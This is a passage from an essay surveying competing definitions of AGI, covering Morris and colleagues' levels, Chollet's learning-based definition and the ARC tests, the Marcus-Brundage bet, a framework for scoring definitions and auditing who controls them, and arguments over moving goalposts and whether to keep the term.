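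Whether people pass the human check at "Competent" depends on which tasks are on the list. The level requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and only people who have a skill count towards its median. In Welsh translation, for example, a system would have to match people who can translate Welsh. A typical adult would fail if the list included many specialist skills like this one, but roughly half of adults would pass if it contained only things that almost everyone does.

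Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* adds that they don't specify how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one or how to measure the human baseline. Morris told the magazine that choosing the tasks was still "an active area of research". Burnell and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, later proposed their ten faculties and sample of adults to fill some of these gaps.

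Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to having only "narrow" and "general", because generality comes in degrees. Their five grades, above a zero for systems that can't do anything, are:

- one task
- a group of closely related tasks
- several different domains
- most human cognitive domains
- all human cognitive tasks

They put the Go program AlphaGo in the lowest of the five grades, Waymo's self-driving cars in the next, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools in the middle. This separates systems that Morris and colleagues would group together as narrow. But the middle grade is still very wide, since Claude could operate a web browser and ChatGPT-3.5 could only chat.

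If generality comes in degrees, a definition of AGI needs a cut-off. No individual person reaches the top grade, and the human check suggests setting the cut-off at the grade that typical people reach.

### Defining intelligence by learning

Morris and colleagues treat learning as one requirement among many, whereas François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence entirely by how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks. The measure takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

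Chollet's reason is that developers can produce skill without much intelligence by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. A chess program that looks up every move in a ready-made table has learned nothing, however well it plays. Suppose two players who know equally little about chess become equally skilled, one after a hundred games and the other after a million. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent over this range of tasks.

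Chollet did not present this as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive idea of intelligence reduces to it. A retired judge who is slow to learn new software may still reason very well about a difficult case. Starting knowledge is also hard to compare, because people got some of theirs from evolution and nobody can list it.

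Chollet's ARC tests partly avoid this problem by using unfamiliar puzzles that need little prior knowledge. The designers look for tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines, and they make a new test when machines master the old one. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when the designers can no longer find such tasks. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra has since nearly saturated the third version with one of its two harnesses.

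These tests are designed so that people pass them. A narrow system might still pass any one of them because, as Aguilera Briones notes, a test can end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. Researchers therefore have to keep looking for new tasks, and they have to exclude any that depend on having a human body, such as smelling whether milk has gone off.

Under this method, one easy task that a system can't do refutes the claim that it is AGI. Confirming the claim is harder, because not finding such a task is weak evidence if few people looked. Someone could set a limit on the search in advance, such as a hundred designers looking for a month.

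The method also conflicts with Morris and colleagues' preference for tasks that people value, since hardly anyone needs to solve puzzles with coloured grids. But answers to common and valuable tasks are more likely to be in the training data, so a good definition probably needs both kinds of task.

### Ten tasks and a bar set in advance

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten chosen tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check.

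Three of the tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system can miss only two tasks, so to pass it has to do at least one of these three. Hardly anyone could, so the list fails the human check. That is acceptable in a bet about how far AI will get, but if machines managed seven tasks, Marcus would win without having shown that they are less intelligent than people.

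The bet's main advantage is that both sides agreed on the tasks and the bar before they knew the results. Judges will still have to decide what is worthy of an Oscar. Some of the tasks come from a list of five that Marcus published in 2022, which also included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues commented that failing some of those five might rule out AGI, but that it was unclear whether passing all of them would be enough to establish it.

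### Scoring the definitions and checking who controls them

Aguilera Briones's framework rates definitions by how well they could settle a public dispute. It has five criteria, each marked high, partial or low:

- **Testable:** competent people could agree on whether a system meets the definition.
- **Broad:** the definition requires success in varied domains fixed in advance, or on tasks the system wasn't prepared for.
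- **Clear on autonomy:** it states whether a system must set its own goals or may simply respond to requests.
- **Clear standard:** it specifies the comparison human or some other exact bar.
- **Stable:** results from different times remain comparable, and nobody can change the rule after seeing a result.

Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks:

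| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undetermined |
| "Levels of AGI" | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
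| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Chollet's definition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The claim holds only under the definition that received the lowest marks. Aguilera Briones explains that "a well-educated adult" can mean either of two standards, since a system can beat that adult on selected tasks or match the adult across the whole range of human abilities. The claim depends on the easier standard but draws its authority from the harder one. He concludes that nobody can settle the claim until its supporters specify the definition, but he doesn't conclude that it is false.

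The marks are weak evidence on their own, because Aguilera Briones did all the scoring and nobody has tested whether other people would agree. He also assembled the performance definition himself from common phrases, and a more careful version, with its tasks fixed in advance, would score higher on several criteria. *A Definition of AGI* and Chollet's definition measure different things but receive identical marks, so the framework gives no basis for choosing between them.

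The other part of the framework is an audit of who controls a definition. It covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who decides whether a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal that decision, and who can change the definition. For OpenAI's charter, he found that a company with a stake in the verdict wrote the definition and controls any revision, and that the charter names nobody to certify AGI. The ARC tests do better because the competition is public and the organisers disclose their incentives, but the organisers still design the tasks.

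Aguilera Briones stresses that an interest in the outcome doesn't make a definition wrong. He also acknowledges that wider use of the framework would help his own career. The audit is probably the more useful part, because others can check most of its answers without agreeing on a mark.

### Moving the goalposts

Early AI researchers had no agreed definition of intelligence. Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that what counted as intelligence shifted as systems succeeded at tasks that had once been difficult. Supporters of AI often call this moving the goalposts.

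Some of these shifts were fair. Many people expected that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue did so in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it couldn't do anything else. This showed that a machine can win at chess without general intelligence, which was a good reason to stop using chess as a test for it. Dropping the test only because a machine had passed would have been unfair.

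To tell these two cases apart, we can ask the objectors which ability the machine lacks and which new task would reveal this. If they think a system passed a reading exam by memorising the answers, they can give it a newly written passage. If it does just as well, they should drop the objection.

Aguilera Briones also wants changes to apply only to future results and to leave a public record. He considers the move from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 a good example. The designers published the new version and explained why after systems had beaten the old one by using much more computing power. The drawback is that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

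Definitions of AGI can also become easier to meet. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Hawking's case is a good reason to leave out physical tasks, but a machine that meets a current definition may still fall far short of Minsky's prediction.

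Sceptics should also be able to say what would change their minds. If they answer every success with a new demand and never commit to a list of requirements, no evidence can count against them. Some hold that no behaviour could show intelligence, as Searle did about thinking. This is consistent, but they can't use a machine's failures on tests as evidence either. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". That is also consistent, but it applies to people as much as to machines.

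### Whether to keep the term

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares working towards AGI to driving towards the Bay Area. The driver doesn't need to know whether the trip will end in San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose until the car is close, because the route is the same for most of the way.

*Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* uses a holiday in New York to make the same argument, concluding from the current dispute that AGI must be close. Disagreement alone is weak evidence for this, because Legg and Hutter had already collected about 70 definitions of intelligence by 2007. The fact that the same system now meets some definitions of AGI and fails others is better evidence. Even then, meeting one definition doesn't mean the rest are near, because they aren't all close together like the cities of the Bay Area. The surveyed researchers put "every task" and "every occupation"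 more than 50 years apart.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that it is time to stop using the term "AGI". She calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud" that was useful when every AI system was far outside it. If AI had progressed smoothly from preschooler to PhD graduate, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time. But AI's abilities are very uneven, so current systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others.

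Toner suggests naming the specific milestone meant, such as AI that can do all AI research by itself, learn as flexibly as people, or survive without people to run its power stations and make its chips. These milestones have different consequences. For example, automated research could make AI progress much faster, while AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent job losses. She would keep "superintelligence" for now because it is still far away, but by her reasoning that word will also stop being useful as AI approaches it.

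In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to both the term "AGI" and its use as the field's main goal. They argue that the shared term makes people think they agree when they don't, and that its vagueness makes claims hard to refute. They add that definitions of AGI contain hidden value judgements. OpenAI's charter, for example, makes economic value the measure of success without showing that this is a good goal for science or society. Calling a system "general" also lets developers put off deciding what it is for.

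Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals, chosen with the help of more disciplines and communities. Their best argument is that specific goals are easier to test. If the field needs one unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", but this is at least as vague as AGI.

Defenders of the term can reply that a rough shared target still helps people work together. According to Mitchell, "AGI" became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who felt that the field was too focused on single tasks such as chess and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Replacing the term with a list of separate goals could narrow the field's focus again, and could miss the risks that arise when one system has many abilities at once.

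How exactly AGI must be defined depends on how the definition will be used. Aguilera Briones points out that vagueness is tolerable for people who only want a shared vocabulary, and that false alarms are tolerable in an early warning of danger. Contracts and laws need a more exact definition. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that it is impossible to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI. A claim that machines can never be AGI also needs an exact definition.
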